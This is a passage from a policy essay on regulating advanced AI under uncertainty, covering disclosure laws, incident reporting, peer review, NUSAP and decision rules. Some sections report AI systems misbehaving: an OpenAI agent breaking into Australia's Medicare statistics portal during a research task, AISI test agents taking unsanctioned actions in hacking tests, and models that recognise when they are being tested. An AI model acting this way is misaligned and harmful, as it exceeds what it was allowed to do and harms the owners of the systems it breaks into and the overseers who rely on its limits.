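The two groups still differ over what to do about substantive rules in the meantime. Bommasani's group wants research to focus on marginal risk, while Casper and colleagues worry that such requests can become an excuse for inaction. Neither group says how much evidence is enough. Calculating each rule's switching point, where the evidence would change the decision about that rule, would give a more precise answer.

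The line between process and substance is also less clear than Casper and colleagues suggest. An outside assessment before release is a process requirement, but one that takes three months delays the model as much as a three-month approval scheme would. Not all of their 15 goals are "fully risk-agnostic", despite their claim, because somebody has to decide which events a company must report. SB 53 covers incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The law was meant to reveal unknown dangers, but legislators had a different danger in mind, so it missed most of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which hurt nobody.

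### What each instrument can reveal

| Instrument | Unknown it can reduce | Speed | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of test results | What a model can do, and what its developer has not tested | Days or weeks if the tests exist | The developer picks the tests |
| Incident reporting | How models misbehave in practice, including in ways nobody predicted | Days after discovery | The definition is too narrow, or nobody notices the incident |
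| Access for outside researchers | Whether a developer's data support its conclusions | Weeks or months | The developer limits access or redacts the findings |
| Government testing | What a model can do, and how often it misbehaves in known conditions | Days or weeks per model | Too few staff, or models that recognise tests |
| Audits | Whether a company follows its own rules and the law | Months | No agreed standard, or an auditor who depends on the company |
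| Whistleblower protection | Problems that managers know about and conceal | Unpredictable | The law protects too few people |
| Funded trials | Effects on people, such as help for novices or dependence on chatbots | Months or years | The model is obsolete before the results arrive |

Tests and trials answer questions that somebody has already asked. Incident reports and whistleblowers can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for, and they are the best of these instruments for finding such problems. But they are poor at measuring how common a problem is.

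Government testing can fill that gap. When AISI's test agents misbehaved in July 2026, the institute published the total number of runs as well as the incidents. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. That rate applies only to hacking tests like AISI's. Of the two models, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

Few governments have the staff to do much testing. The European Union's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). New York is using $55 million in donations and capital to create a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI and help review companies' safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

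Outside researchers can add to this capacity if companies let them. Testing a model's safeguards often requires trying to get around them, which many companies' terms of service forbid. Bommasani's group wants a legal "safe harbour", similar to existing protections in cybersecurity, for researchers who do this in good faith and responsibly report what they find.

Whistleblower protection is valuable because it can produce evidence even when a company refuses to cooperate. SB 53 includes some protections, but late amendments narrowed who is eligible (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, along with a complaints tool for the public (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The EU could use more sources of information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act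 through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

### Secrets and misleading numbers

Casper and colleagues consider the cost of registering a model "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. That is fair for registration, which may amount to some extra paperwork. Disclosing how a model works can cost a company more and create risks for the public.

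METR's study of Anthropic illustrates both. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted the causes of its faster progress because they were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The second reason is serious because publishing the details might worsen the danger that METR was studying, but it does not justify withholding them from a regulator that can keep them secure.

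Casper and colleagues propose a compromise in which the public gets redacted documents and the authorities get full ones. Other governments can still have trouble obtaining confidential reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that American states share them over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

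Secrecy can also go too far. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government vet advanced models for up to a month before release if developers agree, Newsday reported. The framework for these reviews was confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish it. Withholding a dangerous test result may protect the public, but outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good if the whole procedure is secret.

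A figure can also mislead people even when disclosing it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently published figures for the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but hoped they could inform shared safety standards, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

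Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that pretraining loss is a poor basis for a limit on its own. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the comparison:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, although o1 is much more capable, because developers can use reinforcement learning after pretraining to improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. A limit based on this loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Disclosing it is still useful because it shows how much of OpenAI's progress came from each stage of training, but a regulator would need other data to rank the models correctly. Before requiring developers to report a figure,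 a regulator should decide which question the figure will help answer and check that it does so for past models.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Evidence it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025 and enforcement since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Technical documents, summaries of training data, and risk assessments for the most advanced models |
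| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, quarterly risk assessments, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, quarterly risk assessments, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
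| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December 2026 | Reviews by internal teams and outside auditors |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to its market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the replies are inadequate, the office can evaluate the models itself, according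 to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

New York's law closely resembles California's. Both require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both let the public report suspected incidents and provide for a yearly public summary. A new state office will handle this work in New York, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The main difference is the general deadline for reporting critical incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The two laws share a threshold of 10^26 operations, so they may miss some of the same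 models.

California is already adding to its rules. In September Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent audits and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On 18 November he unveiled recommendations to require independent testing, widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. The recommendations would need new legislation to take effect.

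The White House accord has much less legal force. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The companies have since agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for an independent board committee to review compliance by that date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. If the companies write those standards themselves, a favourable audit may be weak evidence that their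 models are safe.

### What a deadline would have changed in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI asked one of its agents, as part of an internal test, to research public spending on medicines in Australia. When the agent could not get the data it wanted, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show how slowly the news travelled, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts:

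| Date | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

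A 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from 12 August, would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. California's 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by 14 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. To speed up detection, a government would have to separately require companies to monitor their agents, or improve the monitoring of its own systems, which had also missed the intrusion.

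When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If the period started only when a company finished investigating, OpenAI could have taken just as long without breaking the rule. New York's period starts earlier, once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred.

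Even so, the American laws would probably not have covered this case. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. New York's definition covers a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An agent that breaks into someone else's website does not clearly fit. Any report would also have gone to American state officials, who might not have passed it to Canberra. A useful rule would cover unauthorised access even when the harm is small, and require the developer to tell the victim as well as the regulator.

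A reporting rule would also have to specify where to send the report. OpenAI used an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff took almost 36 hours to see the message. An earlier report to the right official would have let the agency fix the flaw sooner. The delay seems to have done little direct harm, but the same delay after a breach of a hospital or power network could do far more.

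OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to report such breaches and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including mandatory reporting, and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It has not released the full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, but the length of the reporting period is undecided, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

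The government will also need to enforce the deadline. Services Australia itself has a poor record of meeting an existing 30-day deadline for assessing suspected data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency notified the privacy regulator of 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of the incident.

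## Who should review the evidence

A law can require developers to hand over test results and incident reports, but someone still has to judge whether the results support the developers' conclusions. In science, other specialists usually do this. Specialists can catch many errors in work on advanced AI, but they may share the developers' assumptions about which questions matter, and some work for the companies whose products they would be judging.

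### Ordinary peer review

In ordinary peer review, a journal or funding body sends work to a few experts in the same subject. They check its method and reasoning, usually without repeating the experiment, and recommend whether to accept it. Funtowicz and Ravetz think this has worked well enough where uncertainty and stakes are both low, because reviewers in an established field know its methods and can "read between the lines" of a report.

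Even then, reviewers miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of several papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On the first paper, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average.

Funtowicz and Ravetz worry that much policy research relies on computer models that nobody can test against events, with inputs that may be experts' guesses. A reviewer can confirm the calculation without learning whether the model resembles the world. A valid result can also be the wrong one for the purpose. For example, the average concentration of a toxic substance may be adequate for general regulation but hide short peaks that harm vulnerable people. Similarly, a chatbot's average rate of harmful replies could hide a much higher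 rate among suicidal users.

Reviewers must also decide whether the burden of proof falls on those who say a model is safe or those who say it is dangerous. That choice depends on whose harm matters more, and specialists have no more authority to judge that than anyone else. Funtowicz and Ravetz therefore want reviewers to examine the people and purposes behind research as well as its methods and results.

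### The extended peer community

Funtowicz and Ravetz propose an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake in the issue joins the specialists in checking the evidence. For a rule on mental health chatbots, it might include users, bereaved families, therapists and school counsellors. These reviewers bring what the two call "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys and official information that someone has published unofficially. These could include a counsellor's notes on what pupils say about a chatbot, or a leaked test report.

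Such facts can lead to discoveries. Local residents were the first to notice the pattern of vague symptoms that doctors later recognised as Lyme disease, a tick-borne illness. People with AIDS, their carers and activists challenged which problems researchers studied and how they judged treatments, but this made it harder to run trials in which some patients unknowingly received no treatment.

Reviewers with local knowledge can also spot errors that others miss. The United Nations panel describes machine translations into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One translation replaced "antibiotics" with "insecticides" in a message to patients about the intravenous treatment they had received. A reviewer who read only English might approve a medical chatbot without noticing such a mistake.

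Other reviewers notice when researchers have asked the wrong question. *Post-normal institutional identities* (Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli, 2017) discusses the European dispute over genetically modified crops, in which supporters answered the public's hostility with evidence that the food was safe to eat. But an EU-funded study found that food safety was not prominent among people's concerns. They wanted to know why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and whether regulators could stand up to large companies. More safety studies would not have answered these questions. An agency that tests whether an AI system assesses benefit claims accurately could make the same mistake if claimants mainly want to know how to appeal.

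People can also accept every fact in a report and still object to how it frames the subject. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel on AI Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN panel's choice of what counts as an opportunity or a risk reflects political assumptions. The panel warns that a few companies hold too much power over AI, yet it promotes spreading AI worldwide, which McNeil thinks would make more countries depend on those companies. Checking the panel's figures would not reveal this tension.

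Specialists are still needed. A bereaved parent is no better than a statistician at checking a confidence interval, and Funtowicz and Ravetz present the extended community as an addition to technical expertise.

### NUSAP

Wider review works better if people outside the field can see how solid a number is. Funtowicz and Ravetz devised a notation for this, called NUSAP after its five parts. In a short guide, Funtowicz defines them roughly as follows:

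- **Numeral:** the number itself.
- **Unit:** what the number measures, including any date or condition attached to it.
- **Spread:** how much the number might vary through random error.
- **Assessment:** a judgement of how reliable the number is, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic".
- **Pedigree:** how people produced the number and what they mean to use it for, with a grade for each stage.

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994), in *The worth of a songbird*, explain spread, assessment and pedigree by comparison with target shooting. Shots that land close together have a small spread, but if they land far from the bullseye, the assessment should be poor. Pedigree concerns whether there is a target at all.

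Funtowicz and Ravetz use the example of a 1991 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the United States. The total was 6.23 billion dollars, or 0.26% of national income. But the effect on farms alone could have been anything from a loss of 10.6 billion to a gain of 9.7 billion, and five of the 11 items had no figure. They rightly object that the second decimal place is meaningless.

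However, the critics' own arithmetic is wrong. They accuse Nordhaus of an addition error, but only because they counted a saving on heating as a loss. They also suggest a range from a loss of 0.44% to a gain of 0.4%, which covers only farming. Including the other known items changes the range to between a loss of about 0.7% and a gain of about 0.2%. A regulator should have critics' figures checked as well as the original ones.

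### NUSAP applied to one figure

The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. A regulator can use NUSAP to identify the uses and limits of that figure.

1. **Numeral.** The number is "four to seven", which is a wide range because the difference compounds with every doubling.

2. **Unit.** The unit is months per doubling of task length, in human working time. The systems complete tasks of that length only about half the time, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). These conditions are easy to lose. A news story by Le Poidevin about the panel's report gives the same rate for AI's "task complexity", without mentioning software. Readers could conclude that AI is improving this fast at every kind of work.

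3. **Spread.** "Four to seven" looks like a margin of error, but it mostly describes a change of pace. The panel's chart shows a doubling every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months since October 2024. A regulator planning ahead should therefore give more weight to the faster end. The panel's text gives no margin of error for either rate, and METR's newer estimate of about 3.5 months is already outside the range.

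4. **Assessment.** The evidence that progress has sped up is good, because Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, also shows a faster pace since 2024. The exact rate is less certain, and applying it to work other than software would be "optimistic" about AI's abilities.

5. **Pedigree.** The scores below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 (guesswork) to 4 (as good as the field allows).

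| Stage | Illustrative score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the measure | 3 | Human working time is easy to understand, but a 50% success rate is a low bar |
| Collecting data | 2 | The tasks come from one organisation and mostly involve software |
| Calculating the trend | 3 | METR applies one published method to successive models |
| Outside checks | 2 | Epoch AI's index agrees on the direction but measures something else |
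| Use in general AI policy | 1 | The rate may not hold for other kinds of work |

These scores average 2.2, but reporting only the average would hide the main weakness, in the last row. The figure is good enough to help decide how often to review a rule on coding agents, but it is a poor basis for predicting when AI could replace nurses.

People will probably argue about ratings of uncertainty just as they argue about everything else, as a commenter on Funtowicz's guide objected. Another reviewer might give the data a 3, for example. But arguing about whether METR's tasks are varied enough is more useful than arguing about whether to believe the figure, because somebody can settle the first question by adding tasks.

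### Who reviews the main documents on AI

Four kinds of review give outsiders very different roles:

| Process | Who takes part | What they can see | Whether the authors must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | Subject experts, nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | Drafts | They consider comments and use them "where appropriate" |
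| UN panel's preliminary report | The panel's 40 members, with wider consultation planned for later | Members see the drafts, and outsiders see the published report | No stated duty |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Over 1,000 participants, including AI developers | Successive drafts | The drafters consider comments but make the decisions |
| Citizens' assemblies on AI | Members of the public chosen by lottery | Briefings and expert witnesses | Only if the organiser has promised a reply |

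The safety report had the most thorough review of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues list reviewers from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 30 civil society groups. The civil society groups are less independent than they look, because five of them employed people who helped write the report and another, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. Bengio, as chair, had final responsibility, and the writers did not commit to explaining why they rejected a comment.

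The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked much faster than the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its account of the process mentions no outside review before publication. The IPCC takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments review the IPCC's drafts and approve its summaries. The AI panel says it plans to consult more widely and that its next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

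Without outside review, readers have to rely more on the panel members' independence. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the General Assembly appointed the 40 members, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the report names its donors but not the amounts they gave, and does not declare members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

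In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that any of the panel's findings are wrong, but full declarations of interest would let readers judge for themselves.

The EU's code of practice is guidance on complying with a law, so its reviewers argued about duties as well as evidence. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft it, and they revised it several times between autumn 2024 and July 2025.

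Citizens' assemblies are better suited to questions of value. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues describe two British "citizens' juries", which are smaller versions of an assembly. Each jury's 18 members spent five days considering whether it matters more for AI systems to be accurate or to explain their decisions, a question that further tests of the systems could not have answered. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, the jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important.

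None of the four processes gives reviewers a right to see developers' unpublished test results. A developer can offer access voluntarily, as Anthropic did for METR's review of its risk report, but it can also set the terms.

### A dispute over access at OpenAI

Staff who work with outside reviewers can get into trouble over what they share. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

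The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and a reviewer may need some of those secrets to do the work. Even if the company's account is correct, other employees may now be more cautious with reviewers. A written agreement would reduce this problem. It should specify what reviewers may see, who may give it to them, and who settles disputes. If the law requires the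 review, the regulator should settle disputes.

The specialist community is small. The UN panel, for example, cites a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out. Its authors include Korbak, Balesni, Beth Barnes of METR and the panel's co-chair, Bengio. Experts who have written papers together can still criticise each other, but a regulator should not count their agreement as several independent opinions.

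### Objections to wider review

One objection to wider participation is that it gives lobbyists another way to influence the review. Large companies can pay staff to read every draft, while a patients' group may have one volunteer. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that leading AI developers had their own workshops with the drafters of the EU code. There was some reason for these workshops, since developers know things about their models that nobody else does, but the other participants could not challenge what they did not hear. Publishing all comments, with the name and funding of whoever made them, would help, and so would paying smaller groups for their time. Excluding outsiders would not remove bias. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that experts have their own biases, which they may not notice.

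It is also unclear who belongs to the community that reviews the evidence. More than a billion people use AI, so including everyone with a stake is impractical. Funtowicz and Ravetz ask whether the community should include campaigners who want scientists to supply data that helps their cause and suppress the rest. They answer that the community needs a shared commitment to integrity, but that does not settle whom an official should invite. A regulator could reserve some places for people with relevant experience, fill others by lottery, and require everyone to respond to contrary evidence.

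Wider review also takes time, and if it took a year, many of the models in question would be out of date. But not every decision needs the same review. Before an emergency suspension, a regulator might ask three specialists to check the evidence within days, then hold a wider review before making the suspension permanent. The regulator can also consult affected people early about which questions to ask, since the questions will probably change more slowly than the models.

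The hardest objection to answer is that there is little proof that wider review makes conclusions more accurate. The best-known evidence comes from environmental policy. In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002), Thomas Beierle analysed 239 published case studies in which affected groups had helped to make environmental decisions. Most of the cases contained evidence that participants had improved the decision or added new information or ideas. More intensive processes tended to produce better decisions.

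This suggests that outsiders can handle technical subjects. But the study relied on researchers' descriptions of what had happened, and researchers may prefer to write about successes. The study also had no comparison group of similar decisions made by experts alone, and it did not cover AI. A better test would copy Schroter and colleagues' method. Researchers could plant errors, including wrong translations and missing groups of users, in several AI safety reports. They could then send half the reports to specialists and half to mixed panels, and compare how many errors each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

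For now, the case for wider review is strongest where outsiders know things that specialists don't, or where the dispute is about values. It is weakest for narrow technical questions, such as whether a test of hacking ability was configured incorrectly.

### One answer or several

Reviewers who disagree must decide whether to negotiate a single conclusion. A single conclusion helps governments because most have too few technical staff to choose between rival experts, and it gives them a shared account of the facts as a starting point for negotiation. Visible disagreement can also weaken public support for action, even if few experts disagree. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports this effect in a survey experiment with Americans. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited the same effect to try to delay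 regulation.

Stirling argues for "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations and states the assumptions and values behind each. He thinks a single definitive answer is easier for politicians to manipulate because the pressure that shaped it is hidden. He helped write a 2003 British review of genetically modified crops that openly discussed gaps and divergent views. He found that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to win outright. But the approach did not remove political pressure, and the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career.

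The UN panel was asked to document both consensus and disagreement. Its report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures disagreements that readers need to see. Their objection has merit because readers cannot tell which findings all 40 members accept and which some doubt.

A committee can use switching points to decide which disagreements to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that requiring approval before release is justified if the chance of some harm is above 9%. Eight members of the committee put the chance at 4% and two put it at 20%. The average is 7.2%, so a consensus report might advise against requiring approval without mentioning that two members would require it. A committee giving plural advice would report both estimates, explain what the two members believe that the others do not, and say what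 evidence would settle the matter. If the two had said 8%, their disagreement would not affect the decision and could go in an appendix.

A committee should state a consensus when it has one and report any reasoned dissent that could change the minister's decision. Requiring dissenters to give their evidence and declare their interests makes it harder for an industry to manufacture doubt. The minister then has to choose between the interpretations and take responsibility for the choice.

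### A checklist for judging a review

1. **Purpose.** Does the review say which decision it is for, and did anyone ask affected people whether it addresses the right question?
2. **Reviewers.** Do they include specialists who can check the methods and people who know how the system works in practice?
3. **Independence.** Are their employers, funding and past work with the authors public? Do several of them come from the same small circle?
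4. **Access.** Could they see the raw results, failed tests and redacted passages, or only a finished report? Who could refuse them access?
5. **Numbers.** Does each important figure come with its unit, spread, assessment and pedigree?
6. **Replies.** Did the authors publish the main criticisms and explain why they accepted or rejected them?
7. **Dissent.** Does the report include every reasoned disagreement that falls on the other side of a switching point?
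8. **Timing.** Did the review finish before the decision, and does it cover the models now in use?

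## How to choose a rule while questions stay open

Some questions in a regulator's register will still be unanswered at the deadline, however good the studies and reviews were. The regulator then has to choose a rule without those answers, and the several methods for doing so can lead to different rules even when everyone accepts the same figures.

### Expected loss, worst case and regret

The earlier invented example, in which AI might help novices with dangerous biology, shows how the methods differ. The government estimates a 20% chance that the help is large. The last column of the table gives each rule's maximum regret, which is the most by which it could turn out worse than the best choice.

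| Rule | Loss if help is large | Loss if help is small | Expected loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Testing and disclosure | 60 | 3 | 14.4 | 40 |
| Approval before release | 20 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

A government that minimises expected loss would choose testing and disclosure. One that looks only at the worst outcome would choose approval, which limits its loss to 20. One that minimises its maximum regret would also choose approval, because it would lose at most 15 more than necessary, if the scheme proved needless, compared with up to 40 more under testing and disclosure.

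Calculating expected loss requires a probability for every possibility. The method suits decisions that a government makes many times, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. It misleads when officials treat a guessed probability as a measurement, or when one bad outcome would be so severe that later good luck could not make up for it.

The worst-case method uses a list of possible outcomes and the loss from each, but not their probabilities, so it gives a remote danger the same weight as a likely one. If the chance of large help were only 1%, the government would still require approval, even though the expected loss would be about 15, compared with 1 for having no duty.

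The worst-case method also depends on which possibilities officials list. Suppose they add a third, in which the help is large and a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, so domestic rules prevent nothing. The loss would be 100 with no duty, 103 with disclosure and 115 with approval, because compliance costs are added to the full harm. The worst-case method now leads to no duty, however unlikely the new possibility is. Regret is less affected here, because approval would add only 15 to a loss of 100 that no domestic rule could prevent.

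But regret depends on the list of options. Suppose a lobbyist proposes subsidising rapid release, which would bring a gain of 30 if the help is small and a loss of 300 if it is large. No method would select the subsidy. Yet adding it to the list raises the maximum regret for approval to 45 and leaves the maximum for disclosure at 40, so a government that minimises regret would switch to disclosure. Officials who use this method should first remove options that nobody would seriously choose.

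### Precaution

The precautionary principle comes in several versions. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a strict one that forbids any activity that might endanger the public until its supporters prove it safe. Few new technologies could pass, and the rule ignores the harm a ban can do. The European Union's version weighs the harm of regulating against the harm of failing to regulate, which makes it close to a rule of minimizing expected loss.

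A third version applies only to catastrophes. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that when a technology carries a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, a government should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Requiring the risk to be nontrivial prevents the absurd result at 1%, if 1% counts as trivial. But someone has to decide which risks are trivial, so the method still needs a rough probability.

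Some scholars go further and treat extinction as an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so going without it could also risk an infinite loss. If every option carries some chance of an infinite loss, every expected loss is infinite, and comparing expected losses cannot rank the options.

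### Whether an unquantified risk can justify a rule

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too weak to support restrictions, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor precise models to base them on. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

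Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact odds, although he concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He also thinks forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction by splitting it into steps with partial precedents: developers build AI far more capable than people, the AI does not share human goals, and it displaces humanity as invasive species have displaced native ones.

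Splitting the problem up helps people see where they disagree, but it does not produce a reliable number. If each of the three probabilities ranges from 5% to 50%, their product ranges from about 0.01% to 12.5%. Tokson's case that governments may act without a precise figure is stronger than the case that a usable figure exists.

Courts have said that regulators can act on incomplete evidence, but not on speculation alone. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on workplace benzene because the agency had not shown a significant risk, but the lead opinion said the agency did not need anything like scientific certainty. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite incomplete evidence, while ruling out bans based on purely hypothetical risks. An AI rule would therefore be easier to defend in court if the agency documented a plausible route to harm,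 using test results and incidents, than if it relied on a survey of experts' fears.

### A rule that changes with the evidence

An adaptive rule states in advance what evidence will tighten or loosen it. In the example, the government could require testing and disclosure for a year while the biology study runs. It would then require approval if the result was "large", and continue with disclosure if the result was "small".

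If the help is large, the loss in the first year is a fifth of 60, or 12. The study detects large help 80% of the time, so the average loss over the remaining four years is 0.8 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60) = 22.4, for a total of 34.4. If the help is small, the same method gives a total of 3.96. The overall expected loss is 0.2 × 34.4 + 0.8 × 3.96, or about 10.05, which is lower than for any of the fixed rules. The maximum regret is 34.4 − 20 = 14.4, slightly below the 15 for approval.

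That 14.4 is an average over the study's errors. If the help is large and the study misses it, the government keeps disclosure for all five years and loses 60, as it would have without the study. Someone who cares only about the worst outcome would still prefer approval from the start.

The government can adjust this balance by changing the interim rule or what happens after a reassuring result:

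| First year | After "large" | After "small" | Expected loss | Maximum regret, averaged over study errors | Loss if the study misses large help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Approval | No new duty | 9.6 | 20.8 | 92 |
| Disclosure | Approval | Disclosure | 10.05 | 14.4 | 60 |
| Approval | Approval | Disclosure | 10.37 | 6.4 | 52 |

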